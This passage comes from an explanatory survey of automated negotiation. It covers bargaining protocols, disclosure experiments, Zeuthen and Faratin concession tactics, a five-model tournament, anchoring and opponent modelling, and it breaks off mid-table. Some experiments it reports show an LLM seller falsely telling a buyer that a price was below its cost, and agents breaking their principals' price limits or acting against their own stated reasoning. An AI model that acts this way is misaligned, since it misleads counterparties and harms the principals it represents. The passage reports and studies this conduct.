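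LLM agents also miss some trades that would benefit both sides. In one negotiation run by Erdogan and colleagues, where values and costs could range from 20 to 100, a GPT-5.1 buyer valued an item at 26.6 and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4. The seller told the buyer that 25 was below its cost, although it correctly noted in its private reasoning that this price would give it a profit of 2.6. The buyer eventually offered 26, and the seller rejected that too. The surplus was only 4.2, far less than a quarter of the range, so Chatterjee and Samuelson's traders would also have missed this deal.

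More traders or more transactions can reduce the loss. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Preston McAfee's solution for markets with several buyers and sellers. The market drops the least valuable trade if necessary and uses the excluded bids to set the price for the others, so at most one trade is lost and nobody gains by lying. *Optimal Online Learning in Bilateral Trade Through Interest* (2026) notes that full efficiency is possible if the same two parties trade repeatedly and are patient. A firm that orders 200 repairs a year from one shop is closer to this case than one that needs a single repair.

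The theorem applies to agents that exploit every advantage, which language models may not do. When Deng and colleagues kept the limits private, their agents traded in about 92% of cases. The researchers compare this with a theoretical ceiling of about 74% from a related model. But that ceiling is on the share of possible gains under the least favourable distribution of values, not the share of cases that end in a trade, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents beat the theory. The agents may have been less strategic than the bargainers in the theory, in which case training them to bargain harder could make both sides lose some deals.

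### Text, numbers or tool calls

Suppose the seller's LLM agent writes, "Most shops would want 110 for a fast job, but if you can wait, something like 85 might work", and the buyer's agent answers, "Agreed." The software that issues the purchase order has to determine whether there is a deal, and on what terms. A researcher calculating each side's surplus has the same problem.

One solution is to let the agents converse freely but have them mark each offer. *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) is a benchmark of buying and selling tasks in which each message must contain exactly one price in a fixed format. A program called a parser extracts the price, and an agent accepts by writing a set phrase. In a sample negotiation over office software, the seller mentions a total of $12,000 but marks only the $9,600 it then proposes. In another, over a winter jacket, the buyer asks whether the seller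 could do $130, and the marking turns the question into an offer. The instructions also have to specify that the price is for the whole order, so that 10,000 units at $0.40 each appear as $4,000.

Weaker models struggled under these rules. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash reached a deal in every task, while Llama 3.1 8B ran out of time in 48.6% of them. An agent can run out of time because it bargains stubbornly or because it never writes a readable price, so the figure mixes two kinds of failure.

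Marking only the price also leaves the other terms in the prose. The $9,600 was for three years with dedicated support, but the marked offer included neither term. A later version of AgenticPay added other terms to the structured contract, and Liu and colleagues tested whether an opponent could still slip something extra into the text. A scripted buyer offered the full asking price along with an extreme clause, such as a century-long right to refunds. Sellers running on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B consistently refused. The test was small, and a rule in the protocol that only the structured fields are part of the deal can give more certain protection.

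A stricter protocol allows no free text. Deng and colleagues let their agents send only an offer, a counter-offer, an acceptance, a rejection or a notice that they were leaving. This made every message easy to interpret, but an agent restricted this way can't suggest lending the buyer a spare machine or use any of the arguments the argumentation school studied.

Taking away text also affects how models bargain over price. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) ran a negotiation with and without text, with a zone of possible agreement from $225,000 to $235,000. With numbers only, all the LLM buyers opened at exactly $225,000, while people opened nearer the middle. Those were small models of the GPT-4.1 generation, but *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested newer models and found that restricting agents to numbers helped buyers on some models and sellers on others.

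The third option is to let agents talk freely but make binding offers only through tool calls, which are structured commands that ordinary software carries out. Bergemann and colleagues chose this option for their simulator. It is usually the best choice for a contract with several issues, because the agents can explore ideas and the software has a clear record of what they agreed.

The designer has to decide what happens when an agent leaves a field empty. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), each turn consists of a few sentences and a structured offer, and the system fills any missing terms from the other side's previous offer. Suppose the seller's agent offers a repair with fast delivery at 100. The buyer's agent then discusses slow delivery in its message and offers 80, but leaves the delivery field empty. Under this rule, the buyer's agent has offered 80 for fast delivery.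 Requiring agents to fill in every field of a binding offer avoids this problem.

Structured commands make it clear what an agent did, but the agent may still do something it has just argued against. Erdogan and colleagues counted 13 negotiations in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would have lost it money. In 11 of them, it recommended rejecting the offer in its own written explanation. One buyer tried to accept a price of 55 for an item it valued at 41.4, even though it wrote that the result was negative and that it should refuse. The experiment's software had both sides' limits and blocked the trades. A real marketplace usually won't have them, so the principal has to check its own agent's commands against its limit before they reach the protocol.

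### What agents should know about each other

The loss in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem comes from private information, so an obvious remedy is for the protocol to reveal that information. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan and colleagues tested this on ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each agent knew its own values or costs. The protocol revealed nothing more about the other side's at the lowest level of disclosure, a partial hint at the coarse level, and the exact figures at the full level. The agents were told to maximise their own gain, and in the main experiments copies of one model played every role.

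The results were worst in double auctions, where three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next pair, and so on until a bid fell short of its ask. Coarse disclosure revealed how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. Disclosing exact figures instead of rankings reduced the total gains for all of the ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash.

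| Model | Gains with rankings (% of maximum) | Gains with exact figures (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |

The auctions still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. If every profitable match had gone through, the agents would have realised more than 99% of the possible gains. But sellers who knew the buyers' values asked for more, and nearly all the models also bid less as buyers when they knew the sellers' costs. If a buyer with a value of 80 bids 50 because it knows the seller's cost is 40, and the seller asks 70 because it knows the buyer's value, the trade fails and they lose a gain of 40. They could agree on any price between 40 and 80, but because each submits a single sealed price, they have no way to settle on one.

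Disclosure helped more in bargaining between one buyer and one seller, where agents could respond to each other. The coarse hint here was whether a profitable price existed. Erdogan and colleagues scored each outcome by the product of the two sides' gains, scaled so that an even split scores 1 and an impasse 0. With six messages, full disclosure raised the average score for seven of the ten models. For Grok 4.7, it raised the agreement rate from 80% to 100% but cut the average score per agreement from 0.89 to 0.17, slightly below the 0.19 that a 95-to-5 split would score.

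In the third market, agents swapped goods, and the coarse hint was the other agent's ranking of them. With two kinds of goods, seeing the other agent's exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum and raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. Some models used the values to replace a good offer with one that increased their own gains but reduced the pair's total. With ten kinds of goods, finding a good swap was much harder, and exact values improved the results of nine models. These results suggest revealing more when the deal is complicated and less when the agents mainly have to agree on a price.

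Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the exact values to a mediator, another copy of the same model instructed to maximise the total gain. The mediator proposed a swap, which each side could only accept or reject. On the same two-good markets, all four models tested with the mediator got close to the maximum, whereas agents bargaining directly did better with rankings than with exact values. The mediator had a different goal as well as different information, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of withholding the figures from the bargainers. But a marketplace can use such a mediator if both principals trust it with their limits. They have reason to be careful, because when the researchers gave exact figures to only one side of an auction, that side took a larger share.

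Full disclosure also reduced the gains in the auction when different models traded with each other, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points across all six pairings of four models. However, all the main runs used low reasoning effort, and models that think longer might anticipate that greedy prices will fail to match. The researchers also supplied the information themselves, so it was always true, whereas a firm that must rely on the other side's own account of its costs could be misled.

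## Making offers and conceding

Within the protocol, an agent has to decide what to offer first and how much to concede with each new offer. Two agents that know each other's utilities can use Zeuthen's rule. Most agents lack that knowledge, so the designers of classical agents used formulas based on what an agent can observe, such as the time left. An LLM agent usually has no formula, so researchers have to work out its pattern of concessions afterwards from the record of offers.

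### Zeuthen's strategy

Under Zeuthen's rule, the side that would lose the smaller share of its hoped-for gain by accepting the other's offer has to concede. That share is also the highest chance of a breakdown that the side should be willing to risk. Suppose the buyer has offered 65 for a slow repair and the seller asks 90, so the buyer would gain 35 at its own price and 10 at the seller's. If the chance of a breakdown is p, holding out has an expected gain of (1 − p) × 35. This beats a certain 10 as long as p is below 1 − 10/35, or 0.71. In general:

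risk = (utility of own offer − utility of the other side's offer) / utility of own offer

Utility here means the gain over no deal. The seller would gain 30 at its own price and 5 at the buyer's, so its threshold is 25/30, or 0.83. The buyer is less willing to risk a breakdown, so it concedes.

Zeuthen published the idea in 1930. Rosenschein and Zlotkin's *Rules of Encounter* introduced the name "Zeuthen strategy" much later, as Endriss (2006) notes in *Bilateral Negotiation*.

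Subtracting each risk from 1 shows why the rule leads to the Nash bargaining solution. This gives 10/35 for the buyer and 5/30 for the seller. The buyer has the lower risk because 10/35 is greater than 5/30 or, equivalently, because 10 × 30 is greater than 35 × 5. The first product, 300, is the product of the two agents' gains at the seller's price, and the second, 175, is the product of their gains at the buyer's price. So the agent that has to concede is always the one whose offer has the smaller product, and it has to concede enough to make its product the larger one.

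With offers in whole numbers, the buyer moves to 71, which raises its offer's product to 319. The seller answers with 88 (336) and the buyer with 73 (351). The product rises with every concession until it reaches its maximum at a price of 80, which is Nash's solution. *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining* (Dias and Vetschera, 2019) presents this process as a link between two kinds of theory, because it supplies the sequence of offers that Nash left out.

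The rule works less well when only one side follows it. If the seller stays at 90 after the buyer has moved to 71, the rule requires the buyer to wait, and the monotonic concession protocol ends the negotiation without a deal. Even two agents that follow the rule have a reason to break it at the end. Suppose prices can move only in steps of 2 and the agents have reached 79 and 81, where their risks are equal. Whichever agent gives way will gain 19 and the other will gain 21, so each would like the other to move. A seller can also profit by lying. If it persuades the buyer's agent that the job costs 70 instead of 60, the two will meet at 85.

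### Tactics based on time, resources and imitation

*Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) describes a way to concede that doesn't require information about the other side's utilities. The three had worked on a system for British Telecom in which agents for departments such as sales, design and legal advice negotiated over the work needed to give a customer a quote. No agent had information about another's preferences or constraints, or even about whether a deal was possible. The researchers therefore wrote simple functions, called tactics, each of which calculates the next offer from one thing the agent can observe.

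Time-dependent tactics use the deadline. A buyer whose acceptable prices run from min to max offers

min + α(t) × (max − min), where α(t) = k + (1 − k)(t/T)^(1/β)

Here t is the current round and T is the last one. The constant k sets the opening offer, and β sets how the concessions are spread over the rounds. Suppose the buyer opens at 60, will pay at most 100 for the slow repair, and uses k = 0 over ten rounds.

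| Round | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 60.0 | 68 | 89.0 |
| 5 | 61.25 | 80 | 94.8 |
| 8 | 73.1 | 92 | 98.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With β below 1, the agent barely concedes until the deadline is close. Negotiators call this style Boulware, after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for making one offer to the unions and sticking to it. An agent with β above 1, called a conceder, makes most of its concessions in the first few rounds. Faratin and colleagues also give an exponential version of the curve, in which the agent waits even longer to concede when β is small.

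How well a concession curve works depends on the other side's curve. Against a seller that comes down steadily from 100 to 60, the buyer with β = 0.2 pays about 70, while the buyer with β = 5 pays about 90. Two agents that both use β = 0.2 would meet at 80, as two steady conceders would, but not until the ninth round. By then, a discount factor of 0.9 would have cut the surplus by more than half. If both agents are stubborn, the one with the earlier deadline has to concede first.

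Resource-dependent tactics replace time with another resource that can run out, such as the number of shops still willing to negotiate with a buyer. One version sets α to k + (1 − k)e^(−n), where n is the number of shops. With k = 0, a buyer talking to five shops offers 60.27 for the slow repair. It offers 65.4 if two shops are left and 74.7 if only one is. Another version recalculates the deadline during the negotiation, allowing more time when there are more shops and less when the conversations have gone on for a long time.

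Imitative tactics copy the other side's concessions, either as a proportion or as an amount. If the seller has come down from 100 to 90, a buyer at 63 that copies the proportion raises its offer to 70 (63 × 100/90), while one that copies the amount raises it to 73. A third version averages over several of the seller's moves. These tactics protect an agent from conceding to someone who gives nothing back, but two imitators can get stuck, each waiting for a move to copy. One version includes a random element to help it escape. A seller can also exploit imitation by opening at a price no buyer would pay. Cutting that price from 200 to 180 gives up nothing, yet an agent that copies proportions responds as it would to a cut from 100 to 90.

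An agent can combine tactics by taking a weighted average of the offers they produce. If a time-based tactic gives 64, an imitative tactic gives 72, and the agent weights the time-based one three times as heavily, it offers 66. It can also shift the weights during the negotiation, for example towards the time-based tactic as the deadline approaches.

### Trade-offs at constant utility

All these tactics set each issue separately and can only move an offer closer to the agent's limit, so they miss deals that would help the other side without making the agent worse off. *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 2002) added a way to look for such deals. Before conceding any utility, the agent can change the mix of terms while keeping its own utility the same.

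Suppose the buyer's agent is currently seeking a gain of 30, which it would get from either slow at 70 or fast at 100. The seller gains 10 from the first and 30 from the second, so if the seller refuses slow at 70, the buyer's agent should offer fast at 100 before slow at 75.

The agent doesn't know the seller's gains, so Faratin and colleagues had it look for the deal most similar to the seller's last offer. If the seller has just asked for 115 for a fast repair, a fast repair at 100 resembles that offer more than a slow one at 70. With many issues, the agent searches in small steps through deals it values equally, each closer to the seller's offer than the last. On average, the search time grows only in proportion to the number of issues.

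Similarity is a crude guide to what the other side wants. If the seller happened to open with a slow repair at 95, the agent would counter with a slow repair at 70 and miss the deal that is better for both sides. The method also requires a utility function that covers every issue.

### A tournament of five language models

Most of the evidence about how LLM agents concede comes from negotiations over price alone, which are easier to study. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament in which five models haggled over goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings. The models, all at the frontier in 2025 but since overtaken by newer ones, were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3.

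Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which made 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 listings, making 15,000 negotiations. Only 400 of the listings had a zone of possible agreement. The seller posted a price, the buyer replied, and they negotiated for up to ten rounds. Both could look up the item's past high and low prices, but neither knew the other's limit. They made binding offers through tool calls.

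All the models received the same instructions in the prompt to open aggressively, make smaller and smaller concessions, leave if no acceptable deal was available, and calculate their gain before acting. The tournament therefore tested how well models follow bargaining advice, and they might behave differently without it.

| Model | Surplus share (%), buyer / seller | Deal rate (%), buyer / seller | Broke own limit when a zone existed (%), buyer / seller | Broke own limit when no zone existed (%), buyer / seller |
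|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2 / 77.0 | 98.0 / 95.6 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 / 72.6 | 96.7 / 91.7 | 0.10 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1 / 57.7 | 94.0 / 95.2 | 0.25 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 2.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1 / 49.6 | 94.4 / 92.1 | 0.45 / 0.70 | 0.10 / 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3 / 57.6 | 86.4 / 94.9 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.40 / 1.90 |

On the first two measures, which cover only listings where a zone existed, o3 came first in both roles. This is surprising because a seller that holds out for more should lose more sales. The models' offers suggest how o3 avoided that.

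| Model | Seller's opening price as a multiple of its limit | Buyer's first cut to the asking price (%) | Remaining room conceded per round (%), buyer / seller | Rounds, buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.04 | 39 | 47 / 55 | 6.5 / 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.06 | 40 | 51 / 43 | 7.1 / 7.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.07 | 36 | 53 / 52 | 6.1 / 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.97 | 34 | 52 / 50 | 6.7 / 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.14 | 37 | 67 / 54 | 5.7 / 6.0 |

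A seller that will accept no less than 60 would open at 182 and then ask for 115, 85 and 71 if it followed o3's averages. If it followed GPT-4.1's, it would open at 124 and then ask for 91, 75 and 67. The o3 seller concedes more in every round but still asks for a higher price at each step. If the buyer can pay only 75, both sellers come down to a price it can afford. If the buyer can pay 120, the o3 seller might get 115.

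Bergemann and colleagues describe this as price discrimination, or charging each buyer according to what it will pay. A seller that lowers its price in steps finds the price at which each buyer gives in, whereas one that held to a single high price would have lost the buyers that couldn't pay it. Sellers running on o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from buyers running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.7% from buyers running on o3.

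Among sellers, the evidence for very high openings comes from one model, o3, since the other four all opened at around twice their limit. o3 conceded at almost the same rate as Gemini 2.5 Flash but opened much higher, and it got 77% of the surplus, compared with 58% for Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened at almost the same multiple of its limit as GPT-4.1 but conceded more slowly, and it got 73%, compared with 58% for GPT-4.1. So a seller may do well either by opening very high or by conceding slowly.

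Slow concessions gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the lowest deal rate of any seller, but they were still worthwhile. Its surplus share multiplied by its deal rate is 66.6%, compared with 54.9% for GPT-4.1. The models also differ in other ways, such as how well they reason about the buyer, so researchers would have to assign opening offers at random to isolate their effect.

Conceding quickly didn't help buyers close deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded two-thirds of its remaining room each round, yet it had the lowest surplus share and the lowest deal rate. Bergemann and colleagues take this as a warning against agreeable models. Their explanation is incomplete, however, because they calculated concession rates only from negotiations that ended in a valid deal, which excludes the 14% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's negotiations that didn't.

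The researchers attribute the sellers' higher rates of limit violations to a systematic weakness in that role. But the pairwise figures imply that sellers went below their limits in 55 negotiations where no good deal existed, and o3 was the buyer in 50 of them. As a seller, GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of its negotiations against o3 and never against the other models. A seller that keeps to its limit in tests against ordinary opponents may therefore break it against a tougher one. The o3 sellers didn't break their limits in any of these negotiations, even against o3 buyers.

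### Patience on eBay

People who haggle online show some of the same patterns. Bergemann and colleagues compare their results with a 2020 study by Backus and colleagues, which covered more than 25 million negotiations on eBay's Best Offer system. Buyers and sellers there also alternate offers. On eBay, more patient buyers paid lower prices, and experienced traders captured more of the surplus. Sellers' offers fell and buyers' offers rose as the negotiations went on.

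In the tournament, too, patience roughly tracked better results for buyers. The two models that did best as buyers negotiated for 6.5 and 7.1 rounds, and the one that did worst negotiated for 5.7. But DeepSeek-V3 negotiated slightly longer than o3 as a buyer and got 12 percentage points less of the surplus, so negotiating longer isn't enough. Neither study assigned patience at random. An eBay buyer who waits may have other sellers to turn to, which could lower the price by itself.

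In both studies, bargaining also varied with the value of the item, but probably for different reasons. Haggling takes people time, which matters more when the item is cheap, but a few more messages make little difference to software. Bergemann and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash got 17% of the surplus when the buyer's limit was in the lowest fifth and 30% when it was in the highest. They attribute the difference to wider zones of agreement, which leave more room for mistakes. As a buyer, o3 got between 44% and 50% throughout.

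Earlier software had already combined high demands with patience. Bergemann and colleagues cite agents that Green and Plunkett trained in 2022 on past eBay negotiations. Those agents didn't use a language model, and they did better than people by opening more aggressively and bargaining longer.

### Do models use bargaining power?

A good negotiator should hold out longer when it has other options and settle sooner when it is in a hurry. *LLM Rationalis?* tested whether four small OpenAI models do this in a house sale where the seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations per setting. The paper also compared results from the basic setting with earlier data from people.

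They fitted a curve to each side's offers:

y(x) = d + b·tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the turn and y is the offer. The new formula gives an S-shaped curve, in which a negotiator holds firm, moves quickly for a while and then holds firm again. The curve of Faratin and colleagues can't take this shape because it bends in only one direction. In the new formula, b is half the total distance a negotiator moves, a is the pace, and c shifts the period of fast movement earlier or later. The paper calls d the anchor, but d is the middle of the fitted curve, so the buyers' anchor of exactly $225,000 may not have been their first offer.

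The researchers used the pace to calculate a rigidity index, 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the number of turns. The index is close to 1 if a negotiator makes nearly all its concessions in a short burst, and close to 0 if it concedes throughout. When the parties could talk, human buyers scored 0.64, so they made most of their concessions in about two of 5.6 turns. Buyers running on GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008. These numbers are rough because a curve with four adjustable constants can fit five or six offers in many ways.

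People settled at a median price of $230,000, halfway between the buyer's and seller's limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus, while o4-mini settled at $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500.

The researchers then rewrote the prompts to make one side or both strong or weak. A strong seller had a lot of interest in the house and no need to hurry. A weak one wanted to sell during a recession, whatever happened. A weak buyer had young children, a small apartment and no other leads. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the prompts also described the house and recent sales nearby:

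| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, but the seller's strength made no difference for three of the models, and o4-mini got a higher price when it was weak. GPT-4.1-mini was the only model that paid clearly less as a strong buyer than as a weak one. When it wasn't given the details of the house, it settled at $225,000 in every scenario.

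The experiment shows that these models didn't adjust well to changes described in words, but the prices themselves need careful interpretation. The buyers' prompts in these scenarios named $225,000 as the target, so a buyer that insisted on it may only have been following instructions. The limits also stayed the same throughout. In Nash's model, a better alternative changes the outcome by changing what a party gets without a deal, but here that change appeared only as background in the prompt.

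The paper also concludes that better models don't negotiate better. Testing four small models can't establish that, and the tournament results contradict it, since the two Gemini models performed very differently as buyers.

### How much the opening offer determines

Psychologists call the influence of an opening number on later judgments anchoring. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, looked for it in larger models. They ran 100 negotiations per model, with the seller's cost varying between 20 and 40 and the buyer's value between 60 and 80. The seller always opened, and the same model played both sides. They expressed each opening and final price as a position within the zone of agreement, from 0 at the seller's limit to 1 at the buyer's. The rank correlation between opening and final positions was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.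 A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the negotiations by opening position gave the same order as ranking them by final position.

It remained high when the researchers changed the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Between temperatures of 0 and 1, the value rose from 0.90 to 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.71 to 0.90 for Claude.

These correlations overstate the effect, because the same two limits go into both positions. If every seller opened at 50 and every negotiation ended at 45, the opening and final positions would be 0.75 and 0.63 with limits of 20 and 60, but 0.25 and 0.13 with limits of 40 and 80. The positions would rise and fall together even though the prices never changed. Opening and final prices can also move together without one affecting the other, since a seller with a higher cost should both ask for more and settle for more.

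The more telling result is that most sellers got nearly what they first asked for, whatever the limits were. This doesn't show why the buyers moved the price so little. The opening price may have influenced them, or they may have judged it good enough, since it was usually well below what they could pay.

Ríos and colleagues also found that the sellers often chose round numbers. Many opened at 50 regardless of cost, and most other openings were multiples of 5. A seller with a cost of 22 and one with a cost of 38 might therefore make the same first offer. This hides the seller's cost, but the seller earns less than it could have when the buyer would have paid much more.

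As the zone of agreement widened from 10 to 90, the advantage moved from sellers to buyers, at a width of about 50 for Claude and 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sellers' use of familiar numbers may help to explain this. If a seller picks such a number without knowing how much the buyer can pay, a buyer who can pay more keeps most of the difference.

### Where the studies agree and differ

Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in both studies that included it. In the tournament, it came second to o3. Ríos and colleagues, who didn't test o3, had six models each play 120 games as buyer and 120 as seller, with limits of 40 and 60. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to get more than its opponents in both roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a weak buyer. The tournament's prompt contained detailed bargaining advice, while Ríos and colleagues used the standard prompts of an older benchmark, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's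 advantage doesn't seem to depend on one set of instructions.

Results differ on whether buyers or sellers do better. The seller got 61% of the surplus when GPT-4.1 played itself in the tournament, but nothing when the smaller GPT-4.1-mini played itself in the basic version of *LLM Rationalis?*. Model size may be part of the reason, but the setups also differed. Sellers in the tournament chose their own asking price and could set it at two or three times their limit. In the house sale, both sides knew from the start that the asking price was $240,000. This was only 7% above the seller's limit, so the seller had almost no room to open high and come down in large steps.

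For the same reason, a designer can't just copy o3's opening into a repair contract. Its multiple of three worked with buyers that had no other seller and lost nothing by making another counter-offer. A repair shop that asks for 182 when its rivals charge about 90 may not get a reply.

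## Working out what the other side wants

Suppose the buyer's agent is about to settle on a slow repair at 80. The buyer values speed at 30 and it costs the seller an extra 10, so switching to a fast repair at 100 would leave each side better off by 10. The agent can recognize this only if it has some idea of the seller's extra cost. If that cost were 40, switching to the fast repair couldn't benefit both sides at any price.

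The estimate also affects how the gain is split. A buyer's agent that is sure the extra cost is 10 could offer 92 for the fast repair instead of 100, leaving the seller better off by 2 and the buyer by 18. Since sellers gain by exaggerating their costs, a careful buyer's agent relies more on the seller's offers than on its claims about costs.

### Bayesian updating

A Bayesian agent lists the possibilities, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities after every offer. Suppose the buyer's agent considers extra costs of 10 and 40 equally likely. The seller opened with a slow repair at 130, and in round four it offers a fast one at 125. The agent estimates that a seller with the low cost would make such an offer with probability 0.6, and one with the high cost with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule then gives

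P(cost is 10 | offer) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

A second offer with the same two likelihoods would raise the probability to 0.9.

The hard part is finding the likelihoods, since the agent can't see what an offer is worth to the seller. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, got around this by assuming that the other side opens with its best possible deal and then concedes at a roughly known pace. They used a straight line, 1 − 0.05t, so an offer in round four should be worth about 0.80 to the seller. The closer a hypothesis comes to rating the actual offer at that figure, the more likely it makes the offer:

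P(offer | hypothesis) ∝ exp(−(u − u′)² / 2σ²)

Here u is what the offer would be worth to the seller if the hypothesis were true, u′ is the predicted worth, and σ represents the agent's uncertainty about the pace. With prices from 60 to 130, a fast repair at 125 is worth 0.81 to a seller whose extra cost is 10 and 0.59 to one whose extra cost is 40. If σ is 0.14, the offer is about three times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, the same ratio as 0.6 to 0.2. A smaller σ makes the agent learn faster, but also misleads it more if the assumed pace is wrong.

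In the full method, each hypothesis describes a whole utility function. It ranks the issues by weight and gives each issue a simple shape, with the opponent's rating rising, falling or peaking somewhere in the middle. With n issues and m shapes there are n!·mⁿ hypotheses, or about 35 trillion for ten issues and five shapes. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore added a faster version that updates each weight and each shape separately, holding everything else at its current best estimate.

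Like Faratin and colleagues' trade-off method, the agent changes the mix of terms before it concedes any utility. Their method picks the mix most similar to the last offer, while this agent picks the one its model rates highest for the other side. Hindriks and Tykhonov tested several seller's agents against the same buyer's agent in a negotiation over four issues. The Bayesian seller scored 0.83 and its buyer 0.76. A seller using the similarity method scored 0.78 and its buyer 0.77, while one that conceded without considering the buyer's preferences scored 0.64 and its buyer 0.56. With ten issues, the faster version still reached the best deal for its own side, but without prior knowledge of the domain it sometimes made offers that were worse for both sides than earlier ones.

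The assumption about pace fails when the seller is stubborn. Suppose speed costs the seller 10, but it repeats its offer of a fast repair at 125 in every round. The probability of the right hypothesis rises to 0.84 in round five, then falls to 0.48 by round eight and 0.14 by round nine. According to the assumed line, an offer in round nine should be worth only 0.55 to the seller. This offer would be worth so little only if speed were expensive, so the agent wrongly infers a high cost from the seller's stubbornness. Chang and Fujita argue in *A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation* that most methods for learning preferences carry over poorly to varied opponents for this reason, and propose a Bayesian model with a more general assumption about concessions.

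### Frequency models, limits and deadlines

A frequency model estimates the other side's preferences simply by counting. It assumes that the other side prefers the values it offers most often, and that an issue whose value rarely changes is important to it. If a seller makes six offers, all without a warranty, and switches between fast and slow delivery four times, the warranty term stays the same in all five steps from one offer to the next, while delivery stays the same in only one. A simple count would give the warranty five times the weight of delivery.

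Counting is fast even with millions of possible deals. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, a 2015 survey by Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, lists frequency and Bayesian models as the most popular ways of estimating preferences in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. The counts reflect the other side's preferences only if it varies its offers and concedes first on the issues it cares about least. A seller that keeps repeating one offer reveals nothing about its weights, and price would look unimportant under this count because it changes with almost every concession. The method also needs many offers. Classical agents can exchange thousands in less than a minute, but the LLM agents in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament typically negotiated for six or seven rounds.

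Other models estimate the other side's reservation price or deadline. Dajun Zeng and Katia Sycara used Bayesian updating for this in the late 1990s. Their agent starts with several possible reservation prices and bases their initial probabilities on past negotiations. It updates the probabilities as offers arrive, assuming that early offers are far from the reservation price, and uses the probability-weighted average as its estimate. Another approach assumes that the seller follows a time-based concession curve and fits the curve's constants to the seller's offers.

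The other side's limit and deadline are hard to separate. If a seller asks for 100, 96 and 92 in successive rounds, it may be heading for a limit of 60 in round ten or a limit of 80 in round five. A buyer that assumes the limit is 60 and waits for a price of 68 will get no deal if the limit is 80. Every method of this kind that Baarslag and colleagues found dealt with a single issue, such as price, and most required the other side to use a particular type of strategy.

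Baarslag and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that used opponent models reached more efficient deals than people did. In one comparison of prediction methods, every method significantly increased the share of negotiations that ended in agreement. However, they give no overall figure for the benefit and don't rank the models, because most researchers tested theirs in their own setting against their own baseline. In the experiments with interchangeable parts described earlier, a better acceptance condition often helped more than a better opponent model.

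A designer can train an agent on many negotiations to learn how to respond, instead of building an explicit model of the other side. Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, did this with reinforcement learning, which makes an agent more likely to repeat choices that lead to good outcomes. The agents could handle negotiations of different sizes, but adapting to different types of opponent remained a problem.

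### Giving language models the other side's priorities

A language model can describe what the other side wants without any of these methods. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, researchers at Salesforce tested whether it can also use that knowledge to get a better deal. An LLM buyer and an LLM seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in allowance, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. Each side's utility was a weighted sum over these terms, with new random weights in every negotiation. A side scored 1 for the best contract it could get and 0 for either the worst contract within its permitted ranges or no deal, so almost any agreement was better than none.

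In some negotiations, one or both agents received a list of the other side's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The list came with advice to demand something in return for each concession and to leave the other side just enough to accept. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per setting with Qwen3-235B, then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Both are open-weight models from 2025 that newer ones have overtaken. These are the results for Qwen3-235B:

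| Who had a list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Total | Impasses |
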